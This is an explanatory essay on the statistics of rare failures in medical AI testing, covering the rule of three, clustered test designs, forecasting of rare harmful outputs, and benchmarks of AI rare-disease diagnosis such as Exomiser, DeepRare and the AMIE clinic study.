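A small test can easily miss a weakness, and it is even less able to show that a dangerous failure is rare. Often the only evidence is a test in which the failure never happened, but the true failure rate could still be above zero.

Suppose a system fails on a share $p$ of cases and the test cases are independent, so that the result on one tells you nothing about the result on another. The chance of getting through $n$ cases without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

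$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The middle step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which is close when $p$ is small. If the true failure rate were above $3/n$, $n$ cases would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this $3/n$ bound the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications. They give the rule for samples of more than 30.

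### A clinic study with no safety stops

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE, a conversational system from Google, at a primary care clinic in Boston. Before an urgent care appointment, each patient had a text chat in which AMIE took a medical history and suggested possible diagnoses. A physician watched every chat live and had instructions to stop it for any of four reasons:

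- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant emotional distress related to the chat
- potential for clinical harm, in the physician's judgement
- a request from the patient to end the session

The physicians stopped none of the 100 completed chats. The analysis covers the 98 patients who also went to their appointments, so the upper bound on the rate of stops is 3/98, or about 3%. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Google Research reported "strong indications of safety" from this study. The result is also compatible with one stop in every 33 chats. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 chats without a stop.

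Stops also capture only some errors. The supervising physicians spoke up three times without stopping the chat: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as a future one. *The Lancet* has since published the study (Schaekermann, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, 2026). *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026), which covers the published version, reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses also left out the eventual diagnosis for 10 of the 98 patients, and none of those omissions led to a stop.

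The 3% upper bound applies only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere, and the researchers excluded patients with known pregnancies or mental health complaints. If 10 of the 98 patients had a dangerous condition, no failures among those 10 would put the upper bound for such patients at 26%. The team also switched AMIE to a smaller, faster model after 50 chats because of delays. The two models might differ in safety, and analyzing them separately leaves about 50 chats for each and raises the upper bound to 6%.

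*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before believing a report that there was none. The search here was thorough because a physician watched each chat, but the physician could stop a chat only for a danger visible in it.

### Waiting for rare cases to turn up

By the rule of three, a hospital needs about 300 patients with a condition to show that a system misses less than 1% of such patients, and the system must catch all 300. If the condition affects 1 person in 2,000 and the hospital tests whoever comes in, it has to test about 600,000 people to find 300 who have it. The newborn screening programme that Knowles and colleagues followed tested 813,087 babies in a year, and only 432 of them had congenital hypothyroidism.

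Each miss makes the test longer:

| Misses in the test | Cases needed to bound the miss rate at 1% | Patients needed at 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | 600,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | 950,000 |
| 2 | about 630 | 1.26 million |
| 3 | about 770 | 1.55 million |

A system with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing the shortest version of the test, which requires 300 cases without a miss. A hospital that plans for exactly 300 cases will therefore reject many systems that meet its standard.

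Someone also has to find out which of the 600,000 patients had the condition, including those the system cleared, because otherwise every missed case looks like a correct answer.

Large failures take far fewer cases to detect. System A, the imaginary classifier with 98.4% accuracy, catches 40% of dangerous cases, so it would catch five in a row only about 1% of the time. Testing it on five dangerous cases would almost certainly reveal the failure. At a prevalence of 1%, finding five such cases means testing around 500 patients.

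### Many versions of one case

Test makers often expand a small set of cases by writing several versions of each, for instance by changing the patient's sex or adding a detail. Versions of the same case share a medical problem, so a system that gets one wrong will probably get most of the others wrong too.

The design effect measures how much information this costs. Suppose a test has clusters of $m$ responses each, and the correlation between any two responses in a cluster is $\rho$. Each response adds its own variance to the total and also a covariance with the $m-1$ others in its cluster. The variance of the measured failure rate is therefore larger than it would be for independent cases by a factor of

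$$1 + (m-1)\rho .$$

Dividing the number of responses by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry the same information.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* includes 32 responses about each of two emergencies, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). If the correlation $\rho$ between responses about the same emergency is 0.5, the design effect is $1 + 31 \times 0.5 = 16.5$, and the 64 responses provide about as much information as four independent cases. The true correlation may be higher. The chatbot recommended too little urgency in 28 of the 32 asthma responses but only 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis ones, which suggests a $\rho$ of about 0.67 and the equivalent of about three independent cases. An estimate of $\rho$ from two scenarios is very rough.

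Writing more versions of the same scenarios would hardly help, so getting more information requires new scenarios. With $\rho$ at 0.5, two scenarios can never give more information than four independent cases, even with a million versions of each.

The same adjustment applies when a test finds no misses. A developer might report no misses in 300 responses and put the upper bound on the miss rate at 1%. If those responses came from 10 scenarios in 30 versions each, again with $\rho$ at 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 19 independent cases, and the bound would be around 14%.

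Testing several versions of each scenario is still the right way to find out whether a patient's race or sex changes the system's answer, because each scenario serves as its own comparison. But it can't show how often the system fails on emergencies in general.

### Getting more cases without waiting

For a condition that affects 1 person in 2,000, a hospital can avoid testing 600,000 patients by taking 300 known cases from its records and adding a few hundred people without the condition. It measures sensitivity and specificity separately, then combines them using the real prevalence. If half the test set is sick, each sick patient gets a weight of 0.001 and each healthy one a weight of 1.999.

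Such an enriched test set works only if its cases resemble those the system will be used on. Doctors have already recognised the known cases, so these may be the easy ones. The mismatch can be severe, as in the collapsed-lung example, where a test set of diagnosed patients includes many who already have chest drains.

Reweighting also magnifies small errors among the healthy. If a system raises no false alarms on 300 healthy people, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three. If 1 person in 2,000 has the condition, the system's positive predictive value could then be anything from about 5% to 100%. *The First Positive* works through an extreme case, a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. If the test's false-positive rate is 1 in 13,000 instead of zero, its positive predictive value falls from 100% to 4.9%. An enriched set therefore needs many more healthy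 people than sick ones to estimate how often an alarm is correct.

Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual inputs. The tester draws inputs from a distribution $Q$ that favours likely failures, then corrects for the favouritism using the real distribution $P$:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the system fails on } x_i].$$

If one kind of message makes up 1 in 10,000 of the messages a chatbot receives in real use but half of those in the test, each failure on it counts as 0.0002 of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as $Q$ gives some chance to every input on which the system can fail, but a poor choice of $Q$ makes it useless in practice. Suppose the system also fails on a kind of message that makes up 1% of real traffic, but the tester doesn't suspect this and gives that kind a share of only 1 in 100,000 in $Q$.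 A test of 1,000 messages would almost never include one, so the estimate would usually be too low, and the results wouldn't reveal the error. If the test did include one, its weight of 1,000 would raise the estimated failure rate by 100 percentage points.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) raise a different objection in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*: deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test.

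A related method approaches the rare failure in steps. The tester runs a batch of random prompts and keeps those with the most severe results, say the worst tenth. The tester then makes small random changes to those prompts and discards any new prompt whose result is less severe than the cut-off. Repeating this five times reaches behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 100,000, because the probabilities of the steps multiply. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this method with as few as 200 queries to estimate how often language models produce extremely long or repetitive answers.

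This search needs a severity score that rises gradually as prompts get closer to causing the failure. Answer length rises this way, but if a model handles every near miss perfectly and then fails completely, the score can't guide the search. The probabilities also depend on where the prompts come from. Eshra and colleagues built theirs by picking tokens near random points in another model's internal representation of words, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

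Pooling uses data from related conditions. A hierarchical model assumes that the system's miss rates on, say, 20 rare metabolic diseases all come from one common distribution, which it estimates from all 20 and uses to adjust the figure for each disease. Suppose the other diseases suggest a miss rate of around 10%, weighted as if it came from two misses in 20 cases. A disease with five cases and no misses then has an estimated miss rate of 2 in 25, or 8%, which is more believable than zero.

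Pooling assumes that the system handles the diseases in broadly similar ways. If it misses three of five cases of one disease, the same calculation gives 5 in 25, which lowers the estimated miss rate from the observed 60% to 20%. The lower estimate is sensible if the three misses were bad luck, but if the system can't recognise the disease, pooling has hidden the failure the test was meant to find.

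In Bayesian statistics, the information about related diseases is called a prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using such information whenever a failure hasn't yet occurred, because supposedly neutral priors give different estimates. After 98 chats without a stop, one common neutral prior gives an expected stop rate of 1% and another gives 0.5%. The paper also warns against using the 95% upper bound as a cautious guess in later calculations. A hospital that did this would treat 3% as AMIE's expected rate of stops, and might reject AMIE in favour of a worse system with a longer record.

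Experts can also write the cases. The triage test of ChatGPT Health used 39 scenarios based on clinical guidelines, and three physicians independently judged how urgent each one was. Written cases can test a disease that no local patient has had, with a known right answer. But they usually present the relevant facts in order, and real patients don't always provide those facts. In the AMIE study, two patients had to leave because the complaint on their chart wasn't the one they wanted to discuss, a problem few case writers would think of. If a language model writes the cases, it may make the same mistakes about rare diseases as the tested model, and the test would then mark those mistakes as correct.

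In adversarial search, a person or a program keeps changing the input until the system fails, without trying to keep the cases representative. One success proves that the failure exists, which random testing can't rule out, however many cases pass. However, the search doesn't give a failure rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that it can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and can miss real ones by searching the wrong kind of input or getting stuck. The rule of three doesn't apply to a search that finds nothing, because its attempts are neither independent nor drawn from real use.

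### Forecasting failures from small samples

A widely used language model receives far more inputs than anyone can test. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a failure that occurs on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in real use would contain about a hundred. If a test of a million prompts found no failures, the rule of three would still allow for as many as 30,000 failures in those ten billion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that with use on this scale, unlikely events can become certain to happen eventually.

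Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to forecast rare failures from tests that contained none. Their method relies on variation in a language model's answers. A query that gets a safe answer once might get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. They call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, $p$. Even a test with no failures shows which queries have the highest $p$.

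The method converts each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which spreads out the very small values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, implies that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, then in the upper tail

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

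The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the score that one query in $n$ should exceed:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.06% and one in 1,000 has one above 0.7%. On the $\psi$ scale these are about −2.0 and −1.6, a rise of 0.4 for each tenfold increase in queries. Two more steps of 0.4 give −0.8 for one query in 100,000, which converts back to a probability of 11%. The forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will get a harmful answer about one time in nine, far more often than any query in the test.

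A harmful answer can also become likely across many queries that are each unlikely to produce one. If each query gets one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the chance that query $i$ produces a harmful answer. For a million queries with a one-in-a-million chance each, this is 63%.

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is quick to compute. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were.

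The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. The forecasts were therefore either fairly good or very wrong, though even the large errors were small in absolute terms because most of the probabilities were tiny. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, which sampled whole answers and checked them for a key ingredient, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability would exceed 50% in three cases out of four.

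Later tests have had mixed results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for new queries, using 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases each. The researchers randomly assigned 30% of the queries to the evaluation set and made forecasts for the other 70%. This is a weak test because the forecasts covered a set only a little over twice the size of the sample. If the researchers split the paraphrases individually, as the description suggests, nearly every request also appeared in both sets, so the "new" queries were mostly rewordings of queries in the evaluation set.

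Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. This extrapolation was much shorter than most of those by Jones and colleagues.

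The method makes two assumptions, and either can fail. The first is that scores keep following the line as queries get rarer. If they rise faster, the forecast is too low, and if they level off, it is too high. The second is that the sample includes the kinds of input that produce the worst failures. In an experiment by Schwarzer and Niekum, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none, so the line described only ordinary prompts, but a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one attack.

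This probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results. Jones and colleagues generated all their queries about a given substance by giving one model a single instruction, so the queries were very similar. Real prompts are more varied, and some kinds are rare.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose fixing this by training the model until its tail follows the line. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about three and changed the model very little. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters. They acknowledge that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of risk.

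For a hospital, the second assumption is the bigger problem, because a rare disease is a rare kind of input. Testing a system on a thousand patients with ordinary heart complaints might show how its errors grow among such patients, but it would provide no information about giant cell myocarditis unless one of them had it. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts with live queries after release, but this would help only once patients with the disease started to appear.

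## What tests of AI on rare-disease diagnosis show

Researchers who need many rare-disease cases at once usually take them from medical journals and hospital records, where doctors have already made the diagnosis. They hide the diagnosis, give an AI system the patient's features and have it rank the possible diseases. The usual score is Recall@k, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the system's first k suggestions. Recall@1 counts only the top suggestion.

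The features often come as terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary of more than 18,000 abnormalities, ranging from general to specific. For a child with fits and floppy muscles, the terms would include "seizure" and "hypotonia". Some tests also supply the patient's genetic variants, the places where their DNA differs from a reference genome.

### How Exomiser and a language model rank diseases

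Exomiser is a specialist program used by diagnostic laboratories and the UK's Genomic Medicine Service. It has a catalogue of known diseases, each described by HPO terms. If it has only the patient's features, it ranks all the diseases in the catalogue by how well they match those features.

An unusual feature should count for more than a common one in such a comparison. Tools of this kind often measure how unusual a term is by its information content,

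$$IC(t) = -\log f(t),$$

where $f(t)$ is the share of diseases in the catalogue that have feature $t$. A feature of one disease in ten scores 2.3, and a feature of one disease in 1,000 scores 6.9. If the patient and the disease share no exact term, the tool can fall back on the most specific term that covers both. A patient with one type of seizure then still gets partial credit against a disease that causes another type.

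A patient's genetic file often lists thousands of variants, nearly all of them harmless. Exomiser narrows them down in several steps:

1. It discards variants that are common in the population, because a variant that many healthy people carry is unlikely to cause a rare disease.
2. It keeps variants that could change a protein and predicts how damaging each one is.
3. It checks whether the pattern of inheritance fits. A recessive disease, for example, needs a fault in both copies of the gene.
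4. It scores how well the patient's features match the diseases linked to each gene, and also draws on data from animals with faults in the same gene.
5. It combines the variant score and the feature score into one ranking.

Given a description of the same patient, a language model generates a list of disease names. Because it doesn't go through a catalogue, it may leave out the right disease or produce a name that doesn't exist. It is also likely to have learned little about diseases that few documents mention. But it can use details in a doctor's notes that no HPO term captures, and nobody has to code the patient's features first.

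### The benchmark of 5,213 published cases

Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*. The test set was 5,213 patients from 726 publications, who had 378 different genetic diseases. Experts had coded each patient's features as HPO terms, 16 on average. Exomiser received the terms directly, while the language models received them in a short text with the patient's sex and age. Neither Exomiser nor the language models received genetic data.

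The best of the seven language models was OpenAI's o1-preview, in its September 2024 version.

| Correct disease is among the | Exomiser | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| First suggestion | 35.5% | 23.6% |
| First 3 | 46.3% | 31.2% |
| First 10 | 58.5% | 36.8% |

Exomiser's lead is larger when more of the list is counted, so a doctor willing to check ten suggestions would benefit from it even more. It also led among patients with few coded features and among patients with many. The other language models dated from December 2023 to early 2025. The three medical models among them did worse than all the general ones. Medfound-176B named the right disease first in 0.1% of cases, although the researchers could not obtain the version fine-tuned for diagnosis.

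The size of the test is a strength. Reese and colleagues found 36 earlier studies of language models on diagnosis, with a median of 78 cases. In most of them, people judged whether an answer matched the correct diagnosis, which can be subjective. In one study of difficult published cases, two scorers agreed on only 66% of the scores.

The new benchmark replaced these judgements with software that matched each answer to an entry in Mondo, a catalogue of diseases and their relationships, and counted it as correct if it named the exact disease or the close family that disease belongs to. The software found no match for 6% of the language models' answers. Even if 6% of first answers were correct but unmatched, the gap at the top rank would shrink by only about half.

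The setup favoured Exomiser in other ways. Exomiser is designed to take HPO terms as input, while the language models had no original notes, internet access or specialist tools. Several of the researchers also helped to build Exomiser. Its disease descriptions come from the medical literature, possibly including some of the papers the test cases came from. The result is good evidence that a 2024 language model working alone from coded features was worse than Exomiser, but it doesn't show how a model with the same resources would do.

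### How DeepRare combines a language model with other tools

DeepRare, which Zhao and colleagues published in *Nature* in February 2026, gives a language model those resources. The central model, by default DeepSeek-V3 from December 2024, coordinates more than 40 tools. It first converts the doctor's notes into HPO terms. It then searches the web, medical papers and disease databases, and looks for similar patients among 67,795 past cases. Two specialist programs, PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder, and a language model without tools also suggest diseases from the features.

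The central model combines all this into a provisional list of diseases, then looks up each one and tries to rule it out. If it rules out every disease, it starts again with a wider search. The final list comes with an explanation and links to sources. When a patient's genetic data are available, DeepRare also runs Exomiser and gives Exomiser's best candidates to the central model.

Given features alone, DeepRare averaged 57.18% Recall@1 across seven public datasets. The next best system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode (February 2025), averaged 33.39%. DeepSeek-V3 by itself averaged about 27%, and DeepRare's results changed little when the researchers swapped in other central models. Most of the improvement therefore came from the searches, past cases and tools. This fits the finding that language models do much better on rare facts when they can look them up.

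The 57.18% figure is a plain average over datasets, so a set of 40 cases counts as much as one of 2,283. Counting every case equally lowers it to about 46%, because DeepRare did worse on the two largest sets. Neither average is more correct, since the mix of datasets doesn't represent any real group of patients.

When given genetic data, DeepRare ranked the right disease first for 69.1% of 168 patients at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser. At a children's hospital in Hunan, the figures were 63.6% and 58.0% of 162 patients. DeepRare's lead was about 22 patients in Shanghai and nine in Hunan, so chance could account for much of the Hunan lead. DeepRare contains Exomiser, so these comparisons measure what a language model and its searches add to Exomiser's ranking. The additions seem useful, though how much they help varies between hospitals.

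### Why the studies seem to disagree

Exomiser beat every language model in one study, and a system built around a language model beat Exomiser in the other. The two studies tested different things:

| | Reese and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues, features only |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model alone | o1-preview, 23.6% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 33.4% |
| Specialist tools | Exomiser, 35.5% | PhenoBrain, 26.8%; PubCaseFinder, 22.8% |
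| Language model with tools | not tested | DeepRare, 57.2% |
| Cases | 5,213 from publications | 5,426 from seven public sets |
| Who graded the answers | matching software | GPT-4o |

Zhao and colleagues concluded that language models outperform traditional tools, but their features-only comparison didn't include Exomiser. Reese and colleagues didn't test a language model with access to tools, so both results can be right.

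The test cases also differ in how rare the diseases are. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 52.8% of the diseases in Phenopacket Store, the collection behind the 5,213 cases, affect fewer than one person in a million, compared with 29.3% in RareBench, which supplied four of DeepRare's seven public sets. The paper pooled 15 studies and got an average Recall@1 of 43.3%, but results varied so much between studies that the average means little. The pooled Recall@1 was 21.7% on Phenopacket Store and 52.0% on RareBench.

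That gap overstates how much harder the Phenopacket Store cases are, because the RareBench figure includes systems with search and other aids, while the Phenopacket Store figure covers only models working alone. The best models working alone scored 19.9% to 23.6% on Phenopacket Store and 32.3% to 46.0% on RareBench. This difference is still large, but rarity may not fully explain it. The researchers could find prevalence figures for only about half of Phenopacket Store's diseases, and models working alone scored only 16% to 20% on MAC Medline, a set of recent case reports whose diseases are about as rare as RareBench's.

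Looking things up also seems to help on the hardest set, Phenopacket Store. Nguyen and colleagues report that a system with access to a structured database of diseases and their features reached 41.4% on it, compared with Exomiser's 35.5%, although the two may not have been tested on the same selection of cases. *aiDIVA*, a diagnostic system that Boceck, Laugwitz and colleagues (2026) published in August, also combines language models with older methods.

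The main models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, so these scores probably understate what a late-2026 model could do on the same cases. A high score from a newer model would be just as hard to interpret, because the problems with case selection and grading would remain.

### From published cases to hospital records

A case report is a tidy account written by a doctor who already knows the diagnosis. Patients in published cases also tend to be typical or instructive, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Hospital records, by contrast, include side effects of treatment and old complaints, and they have gaps.

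DeepRare's Recall@1 was 73% on RAMEDIS, a set of cases that researchers had submitted to a database. It was 29% on MIMIC-IV-Rare, a set of 1,875 discharge summaries from a Boston hospital. The best of the other systems on MIMIC-IV-Rare, a DeepSeek model with web search, reached 20%.

The drop probably has several causes. MIMIC-IV-Rare covers 355 diseases, while RAMEDIS covers 74, with about eight cases of each. A discharge summary may also describe an admission that had little to do with the patient's rare disease. The researchers used GPT-4o to decide from billing codes which patients had a rare disease, so some of the diagnoses used as correct answers may be wrong.

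Hospital records don't always produce low scores. DeepRare scored 58% on 975 cases from Xinhua Hospital, although those patients had only four coded features on average. Its scores there varied widely with which patients were selected. Using features alone, it scored 39.9% on the 168 patients with genetic data and 64.4% on 163 patients in a comparison with doctors. Any one of these figures alone could badly mislead a hospital about how the system would do on its own patients.

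### Perfect scores on one or two cases

The first version of the DeepRare preprint, from 2025, claimed 100% accuracy on 1,013 diseases. Zhao and colleagues left this claim out of the abstract they published in *Nature*. The claim shows how misleading results for individual diseases can be when there are very few cases of each.

The tests covered 2,919 diseases, with about two cases per disease. A system with no special strength in any disease and a 57% chance of success on every case would get both cases right for $0.57^2$, or about 32.5%, of the diseases. That is roughly 950 diseases with a perfect score, close to the 1,013 in the claim.

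The cases were spread unevenly across diseases. The largest dataset, DDD, has 2,283 cases covering 2,150 diseases, so at least 2,017 of those diseases appear in it only once. A model that diagnoses a disease's only case correctly scores 100% on that disease, but this result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%. Many DDD entries may also be summaries of a disease rather than individual patients, because the researchers took them from a database that records the features associated with each gene and disease. A summary is easier to recognise than a person who has the disease.

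The current version of the paper reports that DeepRare had a Recall@1 above 80% for 31.8% of the diseases with ten or fewer cases. For a disease with five or fewer cases, that requires a perfect score. Comparing DeepRare with other systems is more informative because they were tested on the same cases. DeepSeek-V3 scored above 80% for 23.5% of these diseases and DeepSeek-R1 for 26.6%, so DeepRare's lead here is much smaller than its lead in the overall averages.

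### Unsolved cases at Boston Children's Hospital

Patients whom specialists have failed to diagnose are a harder test. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes a study of 376 such patients, published in *NEJM AI*. Researchers from the hospital, Harvard and OpenAI gave o3 Deep Research, a 2025 model that can search the literature, each patient's HPO terms and a filtered table of genetic variants. Most cases also included data from both parents. The model proposed the most plausible genetic explanation, and at least two researchers reviewed each candidate. A proposal counted as a diagnosis only after a certified laboratory confirmed it and the clinical team told the family.

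The process led to 18 diagnoses:

| Group | Patients diagnosed | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Early psychosis | 2 of 15 | 13.3% |
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 10 of 100 | 10.0% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 4 of 61 | 6.6% |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 2 of 200 | 1.0% |
| All groups | 18 of 376 | 4.8% |

Seven of the 18 diagnoses were rediscoveries, meaning that someone elsewhere had already made them but they were missing from the records the team reviewed. Without them, the yield is 11 diagnoses, or 2.9%. Rediscoveries can still help a hospital whose records are incomplete, and they show that the model could reach the same answers that other experts had reached independently.

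One of the new diagnoses was for a 27-year-old woman whose muscle weakness began at age 9. In another case, the model linked a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 to the child's heart, immune and psychiatric problems, and suggested a missing stretch of DNA that wasn't listed in the data. Genome sequencing confirmed it. That result is stronger evidence of useful reasoning than another correct answer to a published case.

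But the study had no comparison group. Reanalysing old cases often produces diagnoses because scientists keep linking more genes to diseases. OpenAI notes that similar studies also report single-digit gains. In several of the solved cases, public databases already listed the variants as harmful. Running Exomiser again with updated data might have found some of the same diagnoses.

The researchers also didn't measure how much time experts spent on false leads. If the model proposed one explanation for each patient, the experts had about 21 proposals to consider for every confirmed diagnosis. That workload might be worthwhile for a specialist clinic but impossible for a small one. The model's sensitivity can't be calculated from the study, because nobody knows how many of the other 358 patients have a genetic cause detectable in their data.

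The model's confidence might help experts decide where to look first. Before applying the method to unsolved cases, the team tested it on patients with known diagnoses. The model found the correct gene and variant in both of two runs for 48 of 51 patients in one group, and the correct diagnosis for 45 of 57 in another. Its mean minimum confidence score was 85.6 on consistently correct answers and 42.1 on incorrect or unknown ones. Those means don't show how many wrong answers had high scores, which a clinic would need to know before letting the model answer only when confident. The team also used the solved cases to improve its prompts, so the results on them may overstate the method's performance.

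A model's answer can also look wrong because the answer key is incomplete. Spichak (2026) reports in *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* that the model initially seemed to get one of 20 solved cases wrong, but it had found a second diagnosis that the clinicians had missed.

### Comparisons with physicians

Zhao and colleagues compared DeepRare with five physicians, each with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases. DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 64.4% of 163 cases, compared with an average of 54.6% for the physicians. It listed the right disease among its first five suggestions in 78.5% of cases, compared with 65.6% for the physicians. The physicians could use search engines but no AI.

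The physicians were a strong comparison group, and a ten-point lead over them is impressive. However, they saw only the HPO terms that software had extracted from the notes, and they couldn't examine the patient, ask questions or order tests. The researchers also removed 37 of the original 200 cases because the physicians considered them unreasonable, as the notes contained too little information. The result therefore applies to ranking diseases from a short list of features, which is one part of a specialist's work.

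A more dramatic comparison deserves much less weight. In *Comparative analysis of large language models on rare disease identification*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four models from 2024 on 152 Chinese cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet included the right disease among five suggestions in 78.9% of cases, compared with 26.3% for "human physicians". The human score comes from one kidney specialist, because two of the three recruited withdrew. The cases included muscle, brain and metabolic diseases that a kidney specialist would normally refer to someone else.

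Neither comparison shows what happens when a physician uses the system. An accurate system could still make decisions worse if doctors accept its mistakes. According to Spichak, a study by Aranzazu Viñas suggests that doctors keep trusting an AI's judgement even after new information shows it is wrong. Viñas expects such mistakes to be harder to notice with rare diseases, because doctors have less experience they can use to check the answer.

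### Common diseases, rare diseases and incomplete information

Most of these studies test only rare diseases, so they can't show how much worse a model does on rare diseases than on common ones. Wang, Yang and Guo (2026) compared the two in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*. They gave four Chinese models, as available in early 2025, 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage. The models first received only the patient's history, then the examination and test results.

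Accuracy on COPD was between 82% and 93% at every stage. On polychondritis, which is rare, accuracy rose from 32% to 71% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 36% to 79% for Doubao 1.5 as the models received more information. Both were least accurate on the rare disease at the start, when a doctor still has to decide which tests to order.

The study tested only one disease of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty. Polychondritis affects several organs, and recognising it means connecting symptoms that look unrelated. The researchers also checked whether models chose a common disease despite detecting signs of the rare one, as the tendency to confuse rare facts with popular ones would predict. But the researchers emphasise two other errors, which are failing to spot distinctive signs and ignoring evidence against a diagnosis, such as a negative test.

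DeepRare's failures were similar. Specialists reviewed 200 cases in which the right disease wasn't among its first five suggestions. In 41% of them, DeepRare had weighed the patient's features wrongly, for example by relying on a vague finding and neglecting a distinctive one. In another 38.5%, it had chosen a disease that closely resembles the right one. Only 2.5% involved a factual error in its reasoning. Better access to medical facts may therefore do little to reduce these failures, while a genetic test could separate many of the look-alikes.

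A larger study found the same weakness early in a case, though not specifically for rare diseases. HealthDay (2026) reports that Arya Rao and colleagues tested 21 models, from Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) to Grok 4 (2025), on 29 written cases. Every model failed more than 80% of the time when listing possible diagnoses, but less than 40% of the time when naming the final diagnosis. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since a list can be wrong in more ways than a single answer. Still, models would probably do worse at a first appointment than on a test that supplies all the findings at once, because someone has to think of a rare disease before testing for it.

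### When a model grades the answers

A disease can have many names, so deciding whether an answer is correct takes some medical knowledge. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to find the position of the right disease in each list, and separately checked how reliably it did this. Other studies have models grade whole explanations, which is much riskier.

Ajmal, Roy and colleagues (2026) measured that risk in *CLExEval*. Clinicians prepared five versions of each of 40 rare cases, from the full story to one without its most important clues, and experts scored two models' answers. GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, correctly diagnosed 95.0% of cases at its best and 32.5% with the least information, but its explanations stayed fluent and well organised.

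The researchers asked four models to grade 142 outputs that the experts had marked as failures. They gave each model the case, the scoring rules and the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini did best, passing 47.9% of the failures. Two other small general models passed 56.7% and 88.7%. The medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B passed every failure for which it returned a valid score. In one example, the automated graders gave full marks to an answer that named a blockage in the first part of the intestine, when the correct diagnosis was a blockage at the outlet of the stomach.

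A lenient grader distorts hard tests the most. If a system is right in a share $r$ of cases and the grader wrongly passes a share $f$ of its mistakes, the measured accuracy is

$$r + (1-r)f,$$

assuming that the grader never rejects a correct answer. With $f$ at 10%, a true accuracy of 90% becomes 91%, but a true accuracy of 30% becomes 37%. With $f$ at 47.9%, 30% becomes about 64%. Lenient grading therefore makes a system look better on rare diseases than it is, and hides part of the gap between rare and common ones.

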